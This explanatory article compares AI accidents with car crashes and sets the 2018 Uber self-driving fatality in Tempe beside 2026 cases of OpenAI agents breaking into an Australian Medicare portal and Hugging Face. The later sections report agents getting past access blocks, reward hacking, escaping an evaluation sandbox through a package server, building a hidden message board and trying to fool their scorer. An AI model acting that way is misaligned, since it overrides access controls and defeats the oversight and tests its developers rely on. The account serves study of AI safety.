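# AI Accidents and Car Crashes: Where the Comparison Holds and Where AI Autonomy Breaks It

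## What the comparison with car crashes claims

People who compare artificial intelligence (AI) accidents to car crashes argue that when an AI system injures someone, deletes a database or breaks into a computer, the event is much like a road accident or any other machine failure. In their view, such events are regrettable and sometimes deadly, but familiar means such as testing, safety standards, recalls and lawsuits can manage them. Critics answer that some AI systems, unlike a faulty brake, choose their own steps towards a goal, and that the familiar means may not be enough for them. Self-driving cars complicate both positions because they are AI systems too, so many of the differences are of degree.

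People use the comparison for opposite purposes. A company may bring up car crashes to calm the public, since few people propose banning cars because of them. A campaigner may bring them up to ask why AI has no equivalent of crash tests and driving licences.

### How an analogy carries a conclusion

An analogy carries a conclusion from a familiar case, the source, to a less familiar one, the target, because they share some features. Suppose a woman who has only ever driven a small car hires a van. The car is her source and the van is her target. Both have pedals, a steering wheel and a gearbox, so she correctly concludes that the van will slow down when she presses the brake. If she also concludes that it will fit under the barrier at her usual car park, she will damage the roof, because fitting depends on height and the van is taller. However many features the source and target have in common,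 they have to share the one on which the particular conclusion depends.

Written out in steps, the car-crash comparison runs as follows:

1. Cars and other machines sometimes fail and hurt people.
2. People designed, built, sold and used those machines, so the failures go back to human decisions.
3. Known safety practice, such as testing, standards, inspection and liability, reduces the failures.
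4. AI systems are also machines that people design, build, sell and use, and they also sometimes fail and hurt people.
5. Therefore AI needs the same safety practice.

Few people dispute the statements about cars, but the difficulty is the unstated premise that safety practice works on cars because of features that AI systems share. Investigators can usually find the part that broke or the mistake that the driver made. Cars stay on roads, and a driver can brake. Trips are numerous and similar enough for crash rates to be informative. The conclusion applies well to AI systems that have these features but needs other support for those that lack them.

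The conclusion can be read modestly, to mean that AI needs at least the safety practice that other machines get, or ambitiously, to mean that it needs nothing more. Hardly anyone objects to the modest reading, and someone can consistently accept it and reject the ambitious one, but a good deal of public argument shifts from one to the other.

### The basic terms

An accident is an unplanned and unwanted loss, such as when a cyclist skids on wet leaves and breaks a wrist. The word does not specify whether anyone was negligent, so some road-safety campaigners avoid it. A malfunction occurs when a part or program does not do what its designers intended, such as when a toaster's spring sticks and the bread burns. Many accidents involve no malfunction. For example, a driver can crash a working car into a wall by pressing the wrong pedal.

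A tool, such as a hammer, works only as a person directs it. An AI agent takes a goal from a person, then chooses and carries out its own steps towards it, usually with software tools. For example, an agent asked for the cheapest train to Edinburgh on Friday searches the timetables, compares fares and fills in the booking form. Autonomy is the degree to which a system selects its actions without a person choosing or approving each one. A robot vacuum cleaner that steers itself around the sofa has more autonomy than one that a person pushes, but neither is conscious or morally responsible for any damage it causes.

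Goal pursuit is behaviour that adapts to obstacles so that it still brings about a certain result. In a simple case, a satellite navigation unit works out another route to the same address when the driver misses a turning. The term describes what a system does and does not imply that the system has feelings.

A system can cause harm by pursuing a goal, without any malfunction. In July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI's models left its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, and newspapers called it "rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026): "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object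 to the same vocabulary for another reason. They fear that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour will overlook management's decisions and so make the company's legal case for it.

### Other comparisons, and their effect on readers

The car crash is one of many analogies for AI. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, collected 55 for the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* and sorted them into five groups.

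| Group | What the comparison concerns | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Essence | What AI is | software, black box, brain, alien |
| Operation | How AI works | autonomous system, agent, pattern-matcher |
| Relation | How people stand towards AI | tool, animal, moral patient, legal entity |
| Function | What people use AI for | adviser, weapon, the new electricity |
| Impact | AI's unintended effects | source of unanticipated risks, pollutant, driver of value shifts |

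Maas has no separate entry for the car crash. The comparison draws on "product", which he lists under essence, "tool", which he lists under relation, and the internal combustion engine, which he lists under function as a technology that makes many others possible.

Maas declines to rank the 55 analogies. In his view an analogy cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less tenuous and more or less suitable for a given purpose. "Product" suits a regulator who wants to apply consumer-safety law, but it leaves out risks that arise while a company is still developing a system, and it fits poorly with injuries to basic rights. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* summarises his advice that officials should ask which features each comparison emphasises and which it hides. Maas's tolerance makes sense for an analogy on its own, but once somebody draws a conclusion from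 it, such as that recalls will be enough, that conclusion is a claim about the world and can be false.

Ordinary Americans also compare AI to machines, among other things. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked a nationally representative sample to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …" and gathered 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. Tools and brains were the most common images, at about 10% each. One respondent compared AI to a car engine, because the more you put into it, the more you get out, and another to a dog that is gentle and loving but may suddenly bite. Over that period, the answers came to portray AI as more human-like, by 34% on the researchers' measure. The images people chose also helped to predict how much they trusted AI, though this kind of survey cannot show which influenced the other.

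Some writers think metaphors strongly influence policy. Sinha argues in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026) that the terms people use for AI distort their understanding of it and misdirect public concern. Maas cites the best-known experiments on the question, which concern crime. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky began by asking 28 people how to deal with a literal virus infecting a city or a wild beast preying on one. People who imagined a virus wanted to trace its source, look for a vaccine and teach better hygiene, while those who imagined a beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it.

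The researchers then gave new participants a short text about crime in an invented city called Addison. One version described crime as a beast and the other as a virus, and participants proposed remedies in their own words. Most people in both groups favoured law enforcement, but the majority was larger among those who read the beast version. Participants had partly carried over the solution for a literal beast or virus to crime. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) reports a later series of experiments in which participants chose from a list of policies. The metaphor still had an effect, although very few participants thought it had played an important part in their choice.

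*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), by other researchers, added a version of the text without any metaphor and found no effect of the framing. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, reported that overall opinion on crime had since shifted and that the metaphors still made a difference with updated materials. Together, the experiments support the limited claim that a comparison can tilt people towards remedies that fit it, sometimes without their noticing, but does not overturn what most of them already think. None of the participants read about AI, so any estimate of the effect of "car crash" is a guess.

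### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the strongest case for comparing AI with ordinary technologies. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. Such technologies transform whole economies but remain tools that people can and should keep under control. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that keeping control of AI requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

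Their view of accidents is close to the five steps above. The companies that develop AI systems and the organisations that use them should bear the main responsibility for preventing accidents, as in other industries. Markets will often give them enough reason to prevent accidents, and regulation should fill the gaps. Many of the methods already exist. Engineers build fail-safes, which bring a system to a safe state when it malfunctions, and circuit breakers, which halt it when a measurement passes a set limit. Computer-security staff follow the rule of least privilege, giving each person or program only the access needed for its task.

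Narayanan and Kapoor support this with history. Steamboat operators, mine owners, meatpackers and airlines all went through periods of competing at the expense of safety, which ended when regulation made companies bear the costs of the harm. Their modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and led the field in safety, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and headed for closure, and Uber had to sell a self-driving unit with a notoriously lax safety culture. They believe that poor safety helped to cause these commercial failures. That is plausible for Cruise, because losing its licence directly hurt its business, but a handful of companies in one closely watched industry is limited evidence for a rule about AI.

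Narayanan and Kapoor also identify a limit to the car comparison. When a vehicle hurts someone, it is fairly easy to attribute the harm to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers immediately. Social media feeds also use a kind of AI, but researchers still disagree about what harm they do. Transport has had more than a century to develop its standards, and in the early decades of cars, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility at all. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. So even on their account, the "known safety practice" of the third step is already available for only some of the systems that the conclusion covers.

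Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between accident and misalignment matters even more for the comparison. Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developer or user intended. It differs from misuse because nobody involved means any harm. It also differs from an accident in their sense of the word, because the system "works as designed or commanded" but the design or command failed to capture what people wanted. They mention a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling one area indefinitely, hitting the same targets for points and never finishing the race. The program worked, but the scoring rule was a poor stand-in for winning. In everyday speech, a loss caused this way would still be an accident, since nobody planned or wanted it. But it would be unlike a brake failure, because no part would have broken.

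Narayanan and Kapoor do not infer that misalignment needs an unfamiliar kind of defence. They call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, because it is still uncertain whether the true risk is above zero. They argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it before trusting it with anything important. This argument depends on bad behaviour appearing early, while little is at stake, so it would fail for a system that behaved well in testing and badly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, and they treat it as an engineering problem, to be solved with better detection and with defences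 outside the model, such as hardened infrastructure.

### The reply, and the authors' later position

The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), rejects the comparison between AI and electricity. Electricity may show that general-purpose technologies take decades to reshape an economy, but that does not show that AI is the same kind of technology. On this view, slow adoption reflects institutions and reveals little about the technology they adopt. Earlier technologies gave people better ways to act on the world with their own minds, whereas AI emulates thought, and people will routinely give AI systems goals.

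Two of the reply's objections bear directly on car crashes. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to make business sense. oliviahelens answers that companies racing one another have reason to tolerate errors, and that a model could be dangerous even if it erred only once. Road safety instead assumes that each crash does limited damage and that engineers can learn from many crashes. The reply also disputes that AI must prove itself before it is given consequential work, and points out that the United States armed forces already use it widely.

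The reply is weaker where it jumps from present systems to an AI that enslaves humanity to solve a mathematics problem. The only mechanism it offers for this is a misunderstood request. It also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labour market of 2035, and that their policy advice can hold even if their premise is false.

The journalist Derek Thompson took a position between the two in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He found the economic record consistent with a normal technology but thought the risks abnormal, because AI develops new capabilities that even its developers did not foresee. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that they had made two separate arguments. Slow adoption explains the gradual effect on jobs, but it does not protect against misuse, because attackers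 do not have to wait for organisations to change their habits. Safety from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on society's resilience, its ability to absorb and recover from harm. This limits what the history of electricity can show about AI's dangers.

In a July 2026 conference address, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) added that "normal" had never meant "like a hammer or a toothbrush". He called the framework correct unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In the most recent statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL on 10 November 2026. They describe advanced AI as transformative, expect the pace of its effects to depend more on human and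 organisational change than on progress in capabilities, and want serious reform of institutions. They see alignment, the effort to make systems pursue what people intend, as only one part of a broad set of defences. They consider resilience the most neglected part and think it should become central.

That position is quite different from the claim that an AI failure is just another car crash. Its defenders and critics now agree that AI could change society profoundly and that existing institutions need improvement. They still disagree about whether extending and reinforcing ordinary safety practice would be enough to handle systems that pursue goals. The answer may depend on the system.

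### Questions to ask of any such comparison

A reader who meets the comparison in a news report or a company statement can test it against the incident in question.

1. Did a part or program fail, or did the system do what someone had built or told it to do, with a result that nobody intended? A mechanic can replace a cracked brake hose, but no spare part corrects a badly chosen goal.
2. Would the system do the same thing again in the same situation? One driver's swerve is weak evidence about other drivers, whereas thousands of copies of one program may all repeat what a single copy did.
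3. Where can the system act, and who can stop it in time? A car needs a road. A program with passwords and an internet connection can affect computers whose owners have never heard of it.
4. What do the safety figures count? Deaths per mile are informative because millions of trips resemble one another, and an AI agent's next task may resemble nothing in its tests.
5. Which people chose the goal, the access, the safeguards and the moment of release, and what did they know at the time?
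6. Which legal category does the comparison bring with it? A car is a product, and a court that likened an AI agent to an employee or an animal might hold different people liable.

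## Two incidents to compare: a self-driving crash and an AI agent's break-in

This section applies those questions to two incidents. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally entered non-public parts of an Australian government portal. The harm differed greatly, but both incidents have a detailed record of what the system and the people around it did.

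### The car and its route

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates transport accidents to find their probable causes. It does not assign blame, and the law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's data and video, which Uber provided.

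The car was a Volvo XC90. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own driving software, eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software did all the driving, including lane changes and stops at traffic lights, but it would engage only on roads that Uber had mapped. Those roads were part of its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which an automated vehicle is designed to drive. Uber also set a maximum speed of 45 mph and ruled out highways, heavy rain and snow, but allowed testing at night. Its cars had driven this route, an 11.2-mile loop, about 50,000 times.

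Uber instructed the operator in the driver's seat to watch the road, hold both hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. On the evening of Sunday 18 March, the operator was Rafaela Vasquez, aged 44.

At 9.58 pm the car was heading north on Mill Avenue on its second lap, and the software had been driving for about 19 minutes. Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the northbound lanes from the landscaped median strip. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet to the north. The median had signs prohibiting pedestrians from crossing there, but its decorative brickwork looked like a path. Herzberg wore a dark coat, her bicycle had no side reflectors, and her blood later tested positive for methamphetamine. The road was dry and had working streetlights.

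### The last six seconds

Uber's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of its class (a vehicle, for instance, normally continues along its lane). Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary.

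The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. To predict that such a person would cross the road, it had to keep detecting them and classifying them as a pedestrian. Its designers had not accounted for jaywalkers, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them during tests.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class given to Herzberg | Prediction and response |
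|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
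| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, with no room left to steer around her; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | The delay ends; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | None recorded | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

The sensors picked up Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. The car slowed slightly before the delay, but only for a right turn.

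Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". When the software calculated that only hard braking could prevent a collision, it delayed braking for a second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. A car at 43 mph travels about 60 feet in that time. The operator was supposed to take over during the delay, but the software gave no signal that it had begun. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently.

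After the delay, the software could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), although police calculated that the car could have managed 0.92 g on that stretch of road. The software would brake if doing so within the limit could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make an impact less severe. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

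Volvo had equipped the XC90 with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

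In its preliminary findings, the NTSB said the car's self-driving system was "operating normally" and had recorded no faults (Connecticut Public, 2018). The final investigation found no mechanical defect either.

### The operator and the company

Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked after the car had hit Herzberg. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. Police found that it was an episode of *The Voice*, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

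A camera inside the car recorded Vasquez looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. One of those glances lasted 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet operators used to communicate with the software. The tablet had no record of her touching it in the 19 minutes before the crash.

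Four days later, police tested the view in the same lighting. An officer driving the car slowly could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet before the point of impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

Nothing in Vasquez's employment record suggested she was a risk. She had completed three weeks of training, supervised the route 73 times in autonomous mode and earned a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Uber had changed her job that autumn. Before then, it had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to log events on a laptop. It then introduced the tablet, which made logging simpler, and gave both tasks to one person so that it could run more cars.

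Uber prohibited operators from using phones, and managers could check by watching recordings from inside the car, but they seldom did unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

The Advanced Technologies Group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Its earlier accidents gave little warning of the crash. Since September 2016, its cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of those another vehicle had hit the test car.

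The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising operators ineffectively and doing too little about complacency, and it traced all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it identified were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

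### Repairs and prosecutions

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car.

After the crash, Uber's engineers removed the one-second delay and made the software brake hard even when that could only soften an impact. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and it considered that pedestrians might jaywalk. Uber and Volvo also made their systems compatible by changing the frequency of Uber's radars and setting rules for which braking command took priority, so Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. In Uber's simulation of the crash with the revised software, the car recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original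 impact and braked in time. All the other Volvo XC90s in the fleet had been running the same system as the car that killed Herzberg.

Uber reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. In March 2019 the county attorney reviewing the case found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez was the only person prosecutors charged. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and was sentenced to three years of supervised probation.

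### The agent in the Medicare portal

Services Australia, the government agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, has a public website for Medicare statistics such as spending figures. On 24 September 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced in New York that an OpenAI agent had broken into the website three months earlier (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026).

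Albanese said that on 18 June, OpenAI's research team had used an internal model for internet research into public spending on medicine. The portal repeatedly blocked the agent, which tried other ways of getting the information until it got past the access restrictions. He said it "didn't accept no for an answer, if you like", which is an informal description of goal pursuit.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament. It reports that the agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI's public models usually have. Before turning to the Medicare portal, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The break-in took place between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still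 18 June in the United States.

The agent reached both public and non-public files. In its notice to Services Australia, OpenAI wrote that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and had obtained a list of files. It had also created a small test file on the government's server and read it back. Albanese spoke of "writing files", in the plural, and said this was still under investigation.

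OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or login credentials, or that it had deleted any data or kept a way to get back in. Albanese said the portal held no sensitive information and the government did not believe the agent had reached anyone's personal details. Neither assurance was final, since OpenAI was reviewing its own conduct and the government's forensic investigation had just begun.

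The Medicare portal was one of several systems involved. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology dated 28 September, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June, during internal training and evaluation. The company named four agencies, as Stanciuc (2026) reported the next day in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*.

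### Fourteen weeks from break-in to announcement

OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only because of the Hugging Face break-in in July. The July incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype working on a benchmark, a standard test of ability. OpenAI then searched through what it described as billions of training and evaluation runs. By 12 August, nearly eight weeks after the Medicare break-in, its security team had a record of what had happened at the Medicare portal. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026) covered a warning about the Hugging Face incident from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency.

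OpenAI did not inform the Australian government for another four weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), an unsigned blog post based on OpenAI's apology and newspaper reports, the company wanted to finish investigating so it could give the agencies a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. This explains the delay after mid-August. Before then, OpenAI did not know there was anything to report.

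The notice was an email to a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public. It arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in. Staff checked the inbox once a day and did not see the message until the following afternoon. They began testing whether the weakness was real on Monday 14 September. They confirmed it on the 15th and reported it to the Australian Signals Directorate that day. Information Age found that the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the incident until nine days after the email.

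Bot Mutiny, citing the *Guardian*, adds that Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for more information until 22 September, and that Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister while Albanese was abroad, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month. Marles said Altman had not mentioned the breach.

Albanese's announcement came 98 days after the break-in. OpenAI took about 55 days to discover the break-in, then knew about it for another 29 before telling the government. Officials spent the last 14 days passing the news along within the government and checking it.

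### The response in Australia

Albanese spoke to Altman on the day of the announcement and told him that the delay and the use of a public mailbox were unacceptable. He set up a taskforce, led by his own department, to review whether the government's procedures were suitable for cyber incidents involving AI and to consider changes to the law. Its members came from the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, among others. The government sought urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police. Albanese said that the incident would also inform the AI standards legislation his government was preparing, and Information Age expects a dedicated AI safety bill in 2027.

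He also referred the incident to a parliamentary committee on AI. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to appear before it on 6 October and said the company had introduced measures to prevent a repeat. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, remarked on Altman's absence from the hearing.

### The incidents side by side

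| | Tempe crash, March 2018 | Medicare portal, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task given | Drive a mapped test route | Research public spending on medicine on the internet |
| Immediate cause | The software predicted Herzberg's path too late and then delayed braking, while the operator was looking down | After repeated blocks, the agent got past the portal's access restrictions |
| Human present | An operator in the driver's seat | OpenAI's research team set the task, but the company did not discover the break-in until August |
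| Harm | One death | Unauthorised access to non-public files and writing to a government server; no known exposure of personal information as of 24 September |
| Time to discovery | Immediate | Nearly eight weeks for OpenAI, and twelve before it notified Australia |
| Who answered for it | Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment; Uber settled with the family and faced no criminal charges | OpenAI apologised, and Kwon appeared before a parliamentary committee |
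| What investigators left open | How Herzberg reached the median; whether the car had begun to slow down for her before Vasquez took the wheel | As of 24 September, the full extent of the access and of the writing to the server |

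## Finding the cause: a broken part or a pursued goal

Looking for a broken part would not have explained either the Tempe crash or the Medicare break-in, but the two had different kinds of causes. Hitting Herzberg did not help the car complete its route, whereas the agent got past the portal's restrictions to reach the information it was looking for. A system with no broken part comes to act this way through its training.

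### From a reward to an unwanted action

Developers train many AI agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grading program scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score has to be something a computer can measure, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. In most attempts, the score rises with what the developers care about. But the adjustment uses only the score, so if the model happens on a way to score well while doing badly on what the developers care about, training strengthens that behaviour too.

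OpenAI found cases of this when it reviewed the training of the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could only send test inputs to the original and compare the results. The agent found a flaw in this setup, reached the original program, copied it into its answer and received a high score. Another agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular last-updated time, which the site offered no way to set. The agent explored the computer it was running on, discovered that its browser had administrator rights, and used them to change the time, which the grader also rewarded. The review found that this kind of probing became more common during one training run.

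When a model is put to use as an agent, people give it a goal and leave out most of the steps. An office manager might ask one to add up last year's travel costs. The agent tries to open a spreadsheet but is denied permission. It could report the problem or ask for access. It could also look for the figures in a colleague's backup, or use a password that someone left in a shared document. In training, the model usually scored nothing when it stopped at the first obstacle, and often scored well when it found a way around. Unless the graders also marked down improper routes, the model has had much more practice at getting past obstacles than at telling which ones to respect.

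When a worn brake hose bursts, the fluid leaks out and the pedal sinks to the floor. A mechanic can fix this by replacing the hose, but an AI system that is pursuing a goal may try another way to reach it after the first is blocked.

### Specification gaming, then and now

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies a scoring rule as written but misses its purpose. OpenAI calls it reward hacking. The usual example is a boat-racing program that circled for points and never finished the race. OpenAI published the example about a decade ago, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) presents it as a forerunner of this year's events. The program could only steer a boat in a game, so gaming the score harmed nobody.

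The agent that copied the library is a 2026 example of the same thing, but it had to find a weakness that its developers did not know about. It also left a record in its chain of thought, the working notes that many current models write before they act. In these notes, the agent considered that copying might undermine the grading, then concluded, "We just need solve. Fine."

Most of the gaming that OpenAI sees is simpler, such as looking up an answer on a public website. The company admits that gaming is hard to separate from legitimate shortcuts in training, because users often want shortcuts. For example, a pupil who notices that a long sum cancels to zero has taken a legitimate shortcut.

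### Moving the obstacle

One practical way to tell goal pursuit from a malfunction is to ask what would happen if somebody moved the obstacle. If the harmful behaviour would change to reach the same result, it was a means to that result. If it would stay the same, or change without moving toward any particular result, a malfunction or a plain error is the more likely cause.

Suppose a car's brakes fail on a hill and it rolls into a garden wall. If the wall had stood ten metres to the left, the car would have followed the same path and missed it.

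The Tempe car was pursuing a goal, but hitting Herzberg was not part of pursuing it. If Uber had blocked a lane on the test route, the software would have steered around the barrier and finished the lap. If Herzberg had crossed fifty metres further on, the software might have misclassified her in the same way, or it might by luck have recognised the danger sooner and braked, but it would not have changed course to hit her. The question therefore has to be whether the harmful behaviour served a goal, not whether the machine as a whole pursues one.

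When the manager deletes the password from the shared document, the office agent turns to the backup. When she locks the backup, the agent writes to the travel company in her name to ask for copies of the invoices. It changes its route each time but keeps working towards the same result. The Medicare portal repeatedly blocked OpenAI's agent, which amounted to a rough, unplanned version of this test.

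An agent that responded to the locked file by asking the manager for access would also be pursuing its goal, but properly. The test detects goal pursuit, and whether that is dangerous depends on which methods the system won't use. A short trial can also miss goal pursuit. OpenAI found that the more reasoning it allowed its agents during the July evaluation, the more likely they were to join in the misconduct, so an agent that gives up within five minutes may behave differently over five hours.

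### The July 2026 evaluation

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had carried out the Hugging Face break-in during a test of their hacking ability. The benchmark, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that keep its public models from such work, to measure the most the models could do. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages from a server inside the company. They found flaws in that server and used them to exchange messages and reach the internet.

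Earlier agents had misused the same server in May and June, and by 4 July they had overloaded it. OpenAI did not realise what it was dealing with. Its security staff closed one of the routes the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, which also wiped the agents' messages. The evaluations then resumed, and by 8 July agents had created a new message board with a different technique and found a new way back onto the internet. Since the old messages were gone, the model and the task were apparently enough to produce the behaviour again.

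Researchers from two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did next. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. OpenAI learned of the breach about a week after it happened (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

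Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. In its first statement, OpenAI had written that the models went there for the test's solutions. But within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags themselves. They had also read the paper on ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scorer would check whether they had used the intended weakness. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the break-in gained them no extra marks.

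This incident involved several broken parts. The package server had unknown security flaws, and OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring to these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. These defects explain how the agents got out and why nobody stopped them, but not why they were trying to get out.

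### Too much persistence, or the wrong goal

OpenAI's July statement described the models as "hyperfocused" on "a rather narrow testing goal". On this reading, the agents had an acceptable goal but pursued it for too long and by too many means. Alternatively, they may have been pursuing something other than what OpenAI wanted, and their persistence took them further from it.

There is good evidence of over-persistence. OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these are probably impossible. Those tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The models' setup also mattered a great deal. In preliminary experiments after the incident, giving the models the instructions and supporting software that customers' versions have could reduce their tendency to attack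 outside systems by a factor of more than 100. A fixed goal should not disappear so easily. But reducing 700 agents to a hundredth would still leave seven, and a single agent started the message board.

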